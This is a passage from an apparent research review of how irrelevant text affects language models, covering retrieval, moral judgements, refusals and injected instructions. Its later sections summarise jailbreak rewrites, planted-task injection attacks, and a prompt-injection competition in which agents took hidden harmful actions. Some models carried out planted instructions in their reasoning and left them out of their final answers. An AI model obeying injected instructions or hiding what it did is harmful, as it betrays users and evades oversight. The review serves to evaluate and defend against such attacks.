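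A small share of a long prompt can still contain many hard negatives. At 100 to 150 tokens per passage, a 128,000-token prompt holds about 1,000 passages, so a tenth of it is about 100 hard negatives. A 4,000-token prompt holds only about 30 passages in total. Llama lost 14.5 points with about 100 hard negatives in the 128,000-token prompt, and the same amount when about 130 filled a 16,000-token prompt. The number of hard negatives may therefore matter more than their share, although Qwen2.5-7B lost considerably more in the long prompt than this would predict.

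The explanation that Gao and colleagues give also points to the number. An attention head scores each part of the prompt and divides its attention according to the exponentials of the scores. If the useful passage scores g, each of H hard negatives scores h, and each of F filler passages scores f, then in simplified form:

attention on the useful passage = eᵍ / (eᵍ + H × eʰ + F × eᶠ)

They illustrate this with 100 distractors and scores of 9 for the useful passage, 8 for each hard negative and 1 for each filler passage. The useful passage gets 97% of the attention with no hard negatives, 71% with one, 21% with ten and 3% with a hundred. Filler gets little attention because e¹ is much smaller than e⁸. In the attention heads that retrieve relevant text in Llama-3.1-8B, hard negatives scored 2 to 3 below the useful passage and filler 7 to 10 below, which supports the assumption that hard negatives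 score much closer to the useful passage than filler does. The formula describes attention, though, and accuracy need not fall at the same rate.

### A filter that removes half of the bad documents

Suppose a system filters out half of the hard negatives and puts harmless filler in their place. If the loss were proportional to their share, this would recover half of it. Llama's results with 128,000 tokens give a very different picture:

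| Share of hard negatives | Accuracy | Part of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% to 50% | 62.0% to about 65% | about 11% |
| 20% to 10% | 70.5% to 72.5% | 12% |
| 10% to 5% | 72.5% to 76.0% | 24% |
| 2% to 1% | 82.0% to 85.5% | 70% |

Gao and colleagues did not test 50%, so that row uses the midpoint of their results at 40% and 60%. With 200 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, so any one of these gains could be due to chance. Still, halving the hard negatives appears to raise accuracy by only a few points however many there were at first, and it recovers nearly all the lost accuracy only when there were very few.

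Real filters delete passages without replacing them, which also shortens the prompt. To separate the two effects, Gao and colleagues started with prompts of 131,000 tokens and deleted only hard negatives from one set and only random passages from another. As the prompts shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved about equally in both sets, which is further evidence that random passages do harm in very long prompts. A system that starts with a badly cluttered prompt might therefore gain as much by deleting random passages as by identifying the hard negatives. Deleting hard negatives was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up 3% of the prompts they had been deleted from and 97% of the others.

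Gao and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize precision (letting in few bad passages) over recall (missing few good ones). Their experiments can't fully support that advice, because the useful passage was always in the prompt. A strict filter will sometimes remove the useful passage, leaving the model to answer from memory or not at all.

### Length and resemblance

Luo and colleagues designed *MUDDLE*, published in August 2026, to separate the harm from extra length from the harm from resemblance. They used 270 questions about 85 long documents, such as financial reports, product manuals and academic papers. To each source document they added two or four hard negatives, or two or four random documents. The random documents were hard negatives for other questions, so both kinds had the same origin and a similar length. These are the accuracies in percent:

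| Model | Source alone | 2 hard negatives | 2 random | 4 hard negatives | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

gpt-5-mini's score fell by 5.6 points with four hard negatives and by 1.5 points with four random documents. The 1.5-point drop is an estimate of the effect of length, and the other 4.1 points are the extra drop from the hard negatives' resemblance to relevant documents. With two documents, the extra drop was 3.0 points. The difference between hard negatives and random documents is statistically significant when the two-document and four-document results are pooled (p = 0.016).

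The prompts weren't exactly matched in length, since the median prompt with four hard negatives was about 21,000 characters longer than the one with four random documents. But the random documents added about 246,000 characters and lowered the score by 1.5 points. At that rate, another 21,000 characters would lower it by about 0.1 points, so length is unlikely to explain the 4.1-point difference.

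The results for the other two models give much less support. Gemini did slightly better with four hard negatives than with four random documents, and Grok did slightly better with two hard negatives than with two random documents. Luo and colleagues ran each condition only once, and a gap of 1.5 points is four questions out of 270, so these reversals could easily be due to chance. The comparison may also understate the effect of resemblance, because some of the random documents could happen to be on the question's topic.

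These losses are small compared with Llama-3.1-8B's, although the longest prompts here are about as long, at very roughly 100,000 tokens. The reason may be that the models are newer, or that they faced at most four hard negatives instead of hundreds. Testing them with hundreds of hard negatives would show which difference matters more.

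## Experiments on moral judgement

In the retrieval experiments, a distractor did harm if it led a model to a wrong answer. Moral questions often have no agreed right answer, but researchers can still check whether a model's verdict changes when they add irrelevant text. Psychologists ran similar experiments on people long before language models existed.

### Smells, noise and disgust

*The Sweet Smell of... Helping* (Baron, 1997) tested whether pleasant smells make shoppers more helpful. An accomplice dropped a pen or needed change for a dollar. Passersby near smells such as baking cookies or roasting coffee were more likely to help and reported better moods. Mathews and Canon (1975) found that lawnmower noise made people less helpful.

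Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) cite both studies in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* when they describe situationism, the view that small features of a situation often explain people's behaviour better than their character does. On this view, someone may pick up a stranger's pen because they are near a bakery rather than because they are especially kind. Critics question the experiments, or argue that character traits can themselves depend on the situation. Shoppers also choose where to walk, so the people near the bakery may differ from other shoppers.

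Experiments on disgust are closer to what researchers now test in models, because they measure judgements. In a typical experiment, people smell or taste something foul and then rate how wrong an unrelated act is. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 such studies and found that disgust made judgements harsher by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. When they corrected for publication bias (the tendency for positive results to be published more often), the estimate fell to −0.01, essentially zero. They consider 0.11 an upper bound, because many of the studies had confounds. An experiment would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11 standard deviations.

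Some of the best-known experiments in this field were very small. Schnall, Benton and Harvey (2008) reported that feeling clean makes people more lenient, based on experiments with 40 and 43 people. *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?* reports no such effect when the experiments were repeated with 208 and 126 people. *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* objects that 41% of the ratings in the replication were "extremely wrong", compared with 28% in the original, which left less room for a difference. But most ratings were below the maximum, so a large effect should still have been visible.

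Other results conflict on whether disgust makes moral judgements harsher or more lenient, and on whether the effect is specific to disgust. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. The ice water produced the harshest judgements. In *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity*, subliminal disgust made 51 people more lenient. Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), however, report in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* that their newer meta-analysis supports the idea that disgust makes judgements harsher. For now, the human evidence is too mixed to predict what a model that imitated people would do.

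### Sixty moral distractors

Shaw and colleagues tested models with 60 "moral distractors", which they define as emotional context that adds no morally relevant facts. Half are images and half are short stories from a psychological database, rewritten to address the reader as "you". The researchers used existing human ratings of pleasantness to choose ten positive, ten neutral and ten negative distractors of each kind. In a positive story, you enjoy coffee and a newspaper on a Saturday morning. In a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party. In a negative one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station. The researchers left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which could reasonably excuse someone from their usual duties.

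They combined the distractors with three sets of questions:

- MoralChoice has 687 clear-cut scenarios, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 dilemmas in which both options break some moral rule, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. The model picks A or B.
- Norm Bank asks whether an everyday action is wrong. The model answers that it is good, acceptable or wrong. The researchers used 500 of these questions.
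- The third set has 250 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The model chooses one of the forum's five verdicts.

Three of the four models are small: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. The fourth is OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1.

For MoralChoice, the researchers read off the probabilities that the model gave to "A" and "B" and calculated the marginal moral action probability (MMAP):

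MMAP = p(follows the rule) / (p(follows the rule) + p(breaks the rule))

Suppose a model gives 70% to the action that follows the rule and 10% to the one that breaks it. When the options are swapped, it gives them 50% and 30%. The averages are 60% and 20%, so the MMAP is 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%. The formula excludes the other 20%, which went to tokens other than A and B.

These are the results for the clear-cut scenarios with added stories. The first four columns of figures are in percent and the last two in percentage points:

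| Model | No story | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Change from none to neutral | Change from neutral to negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 | +0.4 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 | −20.5 | −9.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 | +0.8 | −12.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 | −0.2 | −0.9 |

The paper's headline claim is that moral distractors can shift judgements by over 30%. That figure comes from Llama, whose score fell by 29.7 points, or 31% of its original value, when a negative story, such as one about a frightening stranger, came first. But a neutral story, such as one about untangling hair, lowered the score by 20.5 points, more than two-thirds as much, and a positive story lowered it slightly more than a neutral one. Most of Llama's fall is therefore ordinary distraction.

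The effect of unpleasant content is much clearer in Qwen. Neutral and positive stories raised its score slightly, but negative ones lowered it by 12 points. Gemma showed the same pattern, with smaller changes.

GPT-4.1's fall of about one point is statistically significant, and it looks larger if we count errors. Its average chance of breaking the rule rose roughly sevenfold, from 0.18% to 1.25%, and Qwen's rose by about the same factor, from 2.0% to 13.9%. Across 687 scenarios, GPT-4.1's change means roughly nine wrong choices instead of one.

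In the dilemmas, all four models scored between 1 and 6 points lower with negative stories than with neutral ones. None of the three kinds of story had a significant effect on GPT-4.1 compared with no story. The score is also harder to interpret here because both options break a rule. The researchers calculated it separately for each rule and then averaged the results, so the same choice can count as moral under one rule and immoral under another.

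The images had much weaker effects. Shaw and colleagues tested them on Gemma and a version of Qwen that accepts images, and adding an image lowered the score by at most 1.1 points.

### Harsher on actions, but not always on people

Shaw and colleagues conclude that negative distractors make models more disapproving of others. The Norm Bank results mostly support this, but the Reddit results are mixed. The paper emphasises the verdict that everyone in the story is at fault, which became more likely in all four models. The poster can also be the only one at fault, however, and adding the two verdicts together gives the total probability of blaming the poster. All figures are in percent:

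| Model | Action wrong: no story | Neutral | Negative | Poster blamed: no story | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.4 | 35.0 | 50.2 | 16.2 | 19.7 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.3 | 79.3 | 83.3 | 48.9 | 39.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.9 | 16.9 | 33.1 | 51.8 | 25.7 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.0 | 35.5 | 32.8 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 9.3 |

After a negative story, Qwen was almost three times as likely to call an action wrong, but it blamed the Reddit posters much less often. Llama also became harsher on actions and more lenient towards posters. Over a quarter of Llama's probability went to tokens that aren't verdicts, a share that rose after a negative story, but that explains only part of the change. A bad mood that carries over into every judgement would not produce this pattern.

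Again, much of the change in the Reddit verdicts comes from adding any story. A neutral story halved Qwen's probability of blaming the poster. GPT-4.1 called actions wrong most often after neutral stories, so unpleasantness can't be the main cause there either. On the Reddit posts, negative stories did not significantly change any of GPT-4.1's five verdicts compared with no story, but the model was significantly less likely (by 2.7 points) to answer "not the asshole" after a negative story than after a neutral one.

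The paper's p-values, some below 10⁻³⁰⁰, make the effect of emotion look more certain than it is. The statistical model allows for differences between scenarios but not between stories. With only ten stories of each kind, the negative ones could share something besides negative emotion, such as strangers who behave badly, and testing them on more scenarios wouldn't reveal this. A better comparison would use pairs of stories that describe the same events, one pleasant and one unpleasant.

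### Are the models' values unstable?

Shaw and colleagues show that a single score on a moral benchmark can depend heavily on what else is in the prompt. They argue that their results challenge the assumption that language models have stable value systems, though the results support this conclusion less firmly.

One difficulty is that the MoralChoice prompt describes something that happened to "you" and then asks what you would do. A model could treat this as a story to continue, and a character who has just had a horrible encounter might plausibly be less helpful. When the researchers turned on Qwen's reasoning, it wrote that an earlier experience with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and influenced the decision. That is a prediction about how a character would act, which can change even if the model would still recommend the same action.

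A bad mood might also be morally relevant. We often blame people less for snapping at someone if they have just had a fright. The researchers removed the most extreme stories for this reason, but they acknowledge that moral irrelevance is subjective. The argument that mood is relevant is weak in the clear-cut scenarios, since an unpleasant smell earlier in the day doesn't excuse anyone from helping the victim of a hit-and-run.

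The answer format also matters. The MoralChoice prompt allowed only A or B and ruled out refusals, and the researchers limited the output to three tokens. When they let Qwen reason first, on a smaller set of 50 scenarios, negative stories caused a fall of 1.2 points instead of 7.4. Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context reduced Qwen's fall from 11.9 points to 1.8 but slightly increased Llama's and Gemma's.

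For the Reddit posts, the researchers also used a classifier to measure which moral values, such as care or fairness, the models' explanations appealed to. The measurements typically changed by less than 2%, even when the verdicts changed. If the models' values had shifted, we might expect their explanations to shift as well. Lee and colleagues similarly went beyond the scores to a claim about the models' character when they described lower NoisyBench results on self-awareness and bias as misalignment.

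Finally, three of the models have only 3 or 4 billion parameters. Larger models aren't always more stable at this scale, since Llama 3B was distracted far more than Llama 1B. The largest model tested was by far the most stable in absolute terms, but one large model is too few to show whether size or training is responsible.

### Scatter and shift

"Unstable" can mean that a model gives different answers to the same prompt, or that its answers change when the prompt does. A model that rates an action 2 every time in one condition and 4 every time in another has no scatter within a condition but a large shift between them. A model that gives ratings of 2 and 4 equally often in both conditions has a lot of scatter and no shift.

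Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured both in 15 models. They told each model to play one of 100 characters and answer the 30 questions of a standard moral questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each. They then calculated two scores:

- robustness R = 1 / σ̄, where σ̄ is the average standard deviation of the repeated ratings for one character and one question
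- susceptibility S = the standard deviation between the characters' mean ratings on a question, averaged over the 30 questions

Four of the models show how differently these can behave:

| Model | Robustness R | Average scatter σ̄ | Susceptibility S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

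Claude gave almost identical ratings every time it played the same character, but its ratings shifted more between characters than Llama's did. Across the 15 models, the correlation between R and S was about zero (the paper gives 0.03 in one place and −0.03 in another). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, which rules out a strong link but not a moderate one. Still, asking a model the same question repeatedly is no substitute for testing it in different contexts.

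Shaw and colleagues avoid sampling noise by reading the probabilities directly, but their averages don't separate the two kinds of instability. Llama's 66.5% could mean that it firmly chooses the wrong action in a third of the scenarios, or that it splits the probability between actions in all of them.

Susceptibility in the persona study doesn't measure distractibility, because the assigned character is relevant context. The prompt tells the model to answer as that character, and someone who reveres tradition should answer differently from someone who doesn't, so a model with S = 0 would have ignored its instructions.

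### Tests of larger models

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum. They made three kinds of surface edit: removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail such as the weather, or adding one morally irrelevant sentence of up to 20 tokens. They compared the share of verdicts that changed with the models' disagreement over three runs of the unedited post:

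| Model | Verdicts changed by surface edits | Disagreement among three unedited runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 8.3% |

They conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within the noise, but their comparison overstates the noise. The last column counts a post if any of its three runs differs from the others, whereas the researchers ran each edited post only once and compared the result with the majority verdict. If a model is choosing between two verdicts, a single rerun would differ from the majority only a third to two-thirds as often as three runs disagree. For GPT-4.1, that is between 1.3% and 2.6%, well below the 7.3% seen with surface edits. Surface edits therefore probably change a few percent of its verdicts. The changes went about equally in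 both directions, as they did with gibberish, so the overall rate of blame hardly changed.

Other changes had far larger effects. Rewriting the post from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. On 100 unedited posts, moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts. When the models received only the story and another model classified their free-form replies, 55% of verdicts changed. In the full sample for this experiment, the share of verdicts blaming only the poster fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. A forced verdict can therefore be a poor guide to the advice a model would give in conversation.

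*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) tested newer models by adding an emotion to the action itself, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". The models rated each action from 1 to 7 for acceptability. Positive emotions raised Qwen3-8B's average rating by 1.21 points and negative ones lowered it by 1.15. GPT-5.1's average rose by only 0.12 with positive emotions and fell by only 0.24 with negative ones, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell by less than 0.2 with either.

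These emotions may be relevant, since how someone feels about an action can indicate why they did it. Remorse raised the models' acceptability ratings, as it would for many people. Saim and Jiang report that people don't share the models' general pattern, but they tested only four people on 100 situations. Those four gave slightly higher ratings with both positive and negative emotions (by 0.20 and 0.25 points), and one of them showed the models' pattern. Each person also rated all three versions of a situation, so they could have noticed what was changing, while the models rated each version separately.

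A model can also change its answers too little. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added context to MoralChoice dilemmas that most people would consider relevant, for example by changing unnamed hostages to "your family". Most of the shifts across 22 models made them 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people, the three kinds of context tested shifted answers by 8 to 12 points in the same direction. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than the companies' older ones. That could mean better resistance to distraction or a general indifference to context. Shaw and colleagues' test can't distinguish the two, because a model that ignored everything except the moral rule would get a perfect score. Adding both relevant and irrelevant context to the same dilemmas would show whether a model ignores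 details such as a hairdo but still considers whether the hostages are family.

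## Experiments on refusals and injected instructions

If irrelevant material distracts a model from its task, it may also make the model less likely to follow its safety training. Published attacks have used unrelated material to lower refusal rates. They don't show that such material usually has this effect, because attackers select the material that works.

### Relevance, harm and authority

Ignoring a stray fact, refusing a harmful request and resisting an injected instruction take different abilities. Suppose someone asks an assistant to deal with an email about an unpaid invoice:

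- The email mentions the sender's holiday. To leave this out of a summary, the model has to judge relevance.
- The user asks for help with forging a receipt. The request comes from the right person and is on topic, so the model has to recognise harm.
- The email tells the assistant to mark the invoice as paid. The user could reasonably ask for the same thing, so the model has to know whose instructions count.

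A model could fail at one of these and not the others. It might confuse the holiday with the due date and still refuse to forge anything, or write a perfect summary and then obey the email. The failures could still be linked, because a model that loses track of what a long prompt asked for could do worse at all three.

### Requests written to defeat refusal

Lee and colleagues tested refusals in an appendix to NoisyBench. They took harmful requests from two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, and used two published methods to rewrite them so that models would be less likely to refuse. Then they added a random document or an unrelated chat. These are the percentages of requests that each model refused, averaged over the two benchmarks:

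| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.5 | 76.0 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 38.7 | 37.7 | 43.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 38.2 | 49.0 | 43.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 42.5 | 42.2 | 57.5 |

Adding distractors did not always weaken safety. Random documents raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's refusal rate by about 11 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative increase of 28.6%. In the main tests, random documents also lowered the model's average score by 6 points.

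Most of the other changes could be due to chance. Nearly all the published rates are whole percentages or fractions of 98 or 99, which suggests about 100 requests per benchmark. With 200 requests in total, a change in refusal rate has a standard error of 4 or 5 points. Gemini-2.5-Flash's 15-point rise is too large to attribute to chance. Gemini-2.5-Pro's 11-point rise is just outside the usual margin of error, and the fall for gpt-oss-120b is within it.

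A higher refusal rate might only mean that a model has become more reluctant to answer anything. Lee and colleagues checked this with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that an overcautious model might refuse, and found that refusals of these questions stayed level or fell. They suggest that distractors make jailbreaks easier to detect by amplifying their subtle signs, but they did not test this explanation.

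The rewritten requests may instead be fragile. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* that prompts written to defeat refusal failed when the model also received retrieved documents. If such a prompt depends on its exact wording and surroundings, any added text could spoil it without helping the model recognise harm. XSTest can't settle this because its questions are not rewritten. A better control would be harmless requests rewritten by the same two methods. If distractors made models refuse those more often too, the models would be reacting to the style of a jailbreak.

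### Plain harmful questions

Requests that nobody has rewritten give a more direct test of whether irrelevant text weakens safety training. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, put 346 harmful questions to five small open models. They added random Wikipedia articles on safe subjects, or articles on the topic of the question that did not contain the answer. These are the percentages of harmful questions that the models answered accurately:

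| Model | No documents | Related documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

For every model, random documents also produced the fewest responses that automated judges rated harmful, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. But part of the improvement came from models that refused because they lacked information. Without documents, Phi-4 declined one harmful question because the subject was dangerous, but when given documents about gardening, it declined because they didn't mention the subject. The second refusal is just as safe, but it doesn't involve recognising harm and might disappear if a document contained the answer. When a document did contain the answer, all five models gave far more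 accurate answers to harmful questions, up to 90.7% for Ministral.

Refusals can also rise in very long prompts for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked models questions with false premises, which the models should have corrected. It reports that Claude Haiku refused none of these questions with 2,000 tokens of context and 89.6% of them with 128,000.

Related documents have less predictable effects. An and colleagues tested eleven models from 2023 and 2024, and found that adding five retrieved paragraphs raised Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe responses from 0.3% to 9.2%. The rate was still 7.9% when the paragraphs themselves were safe. The model was also told to answer from the documents, so the added text may not explain the whole increase. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025)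 found that harmful text among the retrieved documents can also cause the opposite error, making a model refuse a harmless question.

For agents, the effect on refusals depended on the model. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful and harmless tasks with up to 200,000 random tokens. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, GPT-5's stayed high, and Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% (to about 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section). These rates are hard to interpret without measuring what the models can still do. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero. Grok also became much worse at carrying out the harmful tasks, so its lower refusal rate didn't make it more useful to someone with bad intentions.

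### Unrelated tasks planted in a prompt

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, planted whole tasks in prompts, from simple arithmetic to competition mathematics. An instruction to do the planted task came with it, and the researchers made sure that a model couldn't satisfy both this and its main task. They also tried ordinary injections, which give a conflicting command without a problem to solve. These are accuracies in percent on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

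| Model | Nothing planted | Arithmetic | Logic puzzle | Command without a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.0 | 89.9 | 84.9 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84.0 | under 1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 80.3 | 16.8 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 74.9 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 63.2 | 49.4 | 31.7 | 50.4 |

The abstract gives losses of up to 60%, but several of these are larger, and DeepSeek-R1 lost nearly all of its accuracy.

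These results are stronger evidence of obedience than of distraction. A confused model guessing among four options would still get about 25% right, so a score below 1% suggests that the model was following the planted instruction. For most models, commands without a problem also did about as much damage as the arithmetic, and harder problems weren't consistently more harmful than easy ones, so the irrelevant reasoning seems to matter less than the instruction. Researchers could measure the separate effect of the reasoning by planting the same problems without telling the model to solve them.

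In 75% of DeepSeek-R1's distracted responses, the model followed the planted task in its reasoning but didn't mention it in its final answer, according to a classifier. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 30%. Someone who reads only the final answers would miss these cases.

The paper also reports that susceptibility increases after reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, a method used to train reasoning models. The evidence is one pair of models, OLMo-2-7B before and after this training, and the text and the table contradict each other. According to the text, the trained version did better without planted tasks and worse with them. The table's column labels show the reverse, with the trained version scoring 9.7% on general knowledge when arithmetic was planted and the untrained one 0.7%. The labels may be switched, but even then a single pair can't show that reinforcement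 learning has this effect in general.

To defend against planted tasks, Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained four small models on about 5,100 correct responses to prompts containing them, then on 1,500 pairs that contrasted a good response with a bad one. Qwen-3-8B's average accuracy on MMLU-Redux with planted tasks rose from 4.5% to 57.8%, still well below its 84.0% with nothing planted. Nearly all of the gain came from the first stage, after which accuracy was already 55.8%. DeepSeek-Llama-8B gained only about 9 points on the same test, and it got slightly worse at judging which of two responses was better. The training and the test used the same kinds of planted task, so the models may have learned to recognise those rather than to work out which instructions to follow.

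### A public competition

Attackers who adapt to each model provide a harder test than a fixed set of injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The models worked as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer, and the participants controlled part of an outside source, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final response showed no sign of it.

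The success rate per attack attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the final results, and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers often lack these advantages, so the rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Even a low rate per attempt gives limited protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, 100 of them with a 0.5% success rate each would have about a 39% chance of at least one success.

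The ranking also depends on the attacks. When the organisers replayed 2,679 previously successful attacks on every model, Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 2.5%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the most vulnerable, at 45% compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning. In the one direct comparison, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without, which is modest evidence that reasoning helps.

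More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation between attack success rates and scores on the GPQA-Diamond science questions was weak and not significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.3, so a fairly strong link remains possible. Still, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, though both score about 85% on GPQA-Diamond. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

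Skill at ignoring irrelevant text would have been little help in this competition, because the organisers chose harmful actions related to the agent's current work, such as marking an important email as read while sorting the inbox. An agent that rejected only off-topic instructions would have accepted these.

### Attention as a possible link

A shared mechanism could still connect the failures. *Attention Tracker* (2024) describes a "distraction effect", in which some attention heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one, and uses this shift to detect attacks. This shift resembles the behaviour of the intrusion heads, which attend to irrelevant text and then give the correct answer less support. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) applies the detector in a realistic agent setting and replaces its single cut-off with a trained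 classifier.

*Heads of Security* (2026) uses attention as a defence against injected instructions, with learned gates for systems that mark where the instructions end and the data begin. Because the boundary is marked, the model doesn't have to work out whose instructions to follow. The boundary can't be used to detect an irrelevant fact in the user's own question or a harmful request from the user, because both are on the trusted side.

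Similar shifts in attention may involve different heads. Researchers could mask a model's intrusion heads and measure whether injections succeed less often than when randomly chosen heads are masked. They would also need to check that the model still follows its user's instructions, since a model that follows no instructions would resist every injection.

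## Correlations across tasks and models

In the attention-head experiments, several kinds of distractor affected much the same heads, but each comparison was within a single model. If distractibility is a trait on which models differ, their distractibility rankings should also be roughly the same across tasks and kinds of distractor. Those rankings should hold when researchers repeat the tests and when they control for general capability.

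### The one-factor model

Suppose each model m has a level of distractibility θₘ that nobody can observe directly. Its score on distraction test j is then

xⱼₘ = λⱼ θₘ + eⱼₘ

The loading λⱼ measures how strongly test j reflects the trait, and eⱼₘ is everything specific to that test, including chance. If the scores are standardised and the e terms are unrelated to each other, the correlation between tests j and k across models is λⱼ × λₖ. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72.

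Four tests are enough to show whether a single-factor model fails. Suppose two maths tests correlate at 0.7, two retrieval tests also correlate at 0.7, and every maths test correlates at 0.2 with every retrieval test. If one factor explained these correlations, the product of the two within-subject correlations would equal the product of two cross-subject correlations that together cover all four tests, because both would equal the product of the four tests' loadings. The products are 0.49 and 0.04, so no single factor can produce these results. They would suggest two weaknesses, one for each subject.

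A good single-factor fit across distraction tests would not be enough to establish distractibility as a trait, because tests that only measured general capability would fit just as well. Ordinary benchmarks already fit a single factor well. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. At that level, two typical benchmarks correlate at about 0.75.

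The usual way to remove capability is a partial correlation. If x and y are two distraction scores and g is a capability score,

r(x, y without g) = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²))

If two measures of resistance to distraction correlate at 0.60, and each correlates at 0.70 with capability, their partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.60 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.22. Capability therefore accounts for most of the correlation between them. If each measure correlated at only 0.30 with capability, the partial correlation would be 0.56.

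This correction can remove too little or too much. A noisy capability score leaves some of the confound in place. But some capability benchmarks have wordy questions, and doing well on them may partly depend on ignoring irrelevant details. Correcting for those scores would also remove some of the variation in distractibility.

### Why accuracy drops rank models poorly

An accuracy drop is a difference between two scores, and differences tend to be less reliable than the scores themselves. If accuracy varies equally among models with and without distractors, the reliability of the drop is

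reliability of the drop = (average reliability of the two accuracies − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

Suppose both accuracies have an excellent reliability of 0.95 and correlate at 0.90 because strong models do well on both versions. The drop then has a reliability of 0.05 / 0.10, or 0.5, which means half of the variation in the drops is noise.

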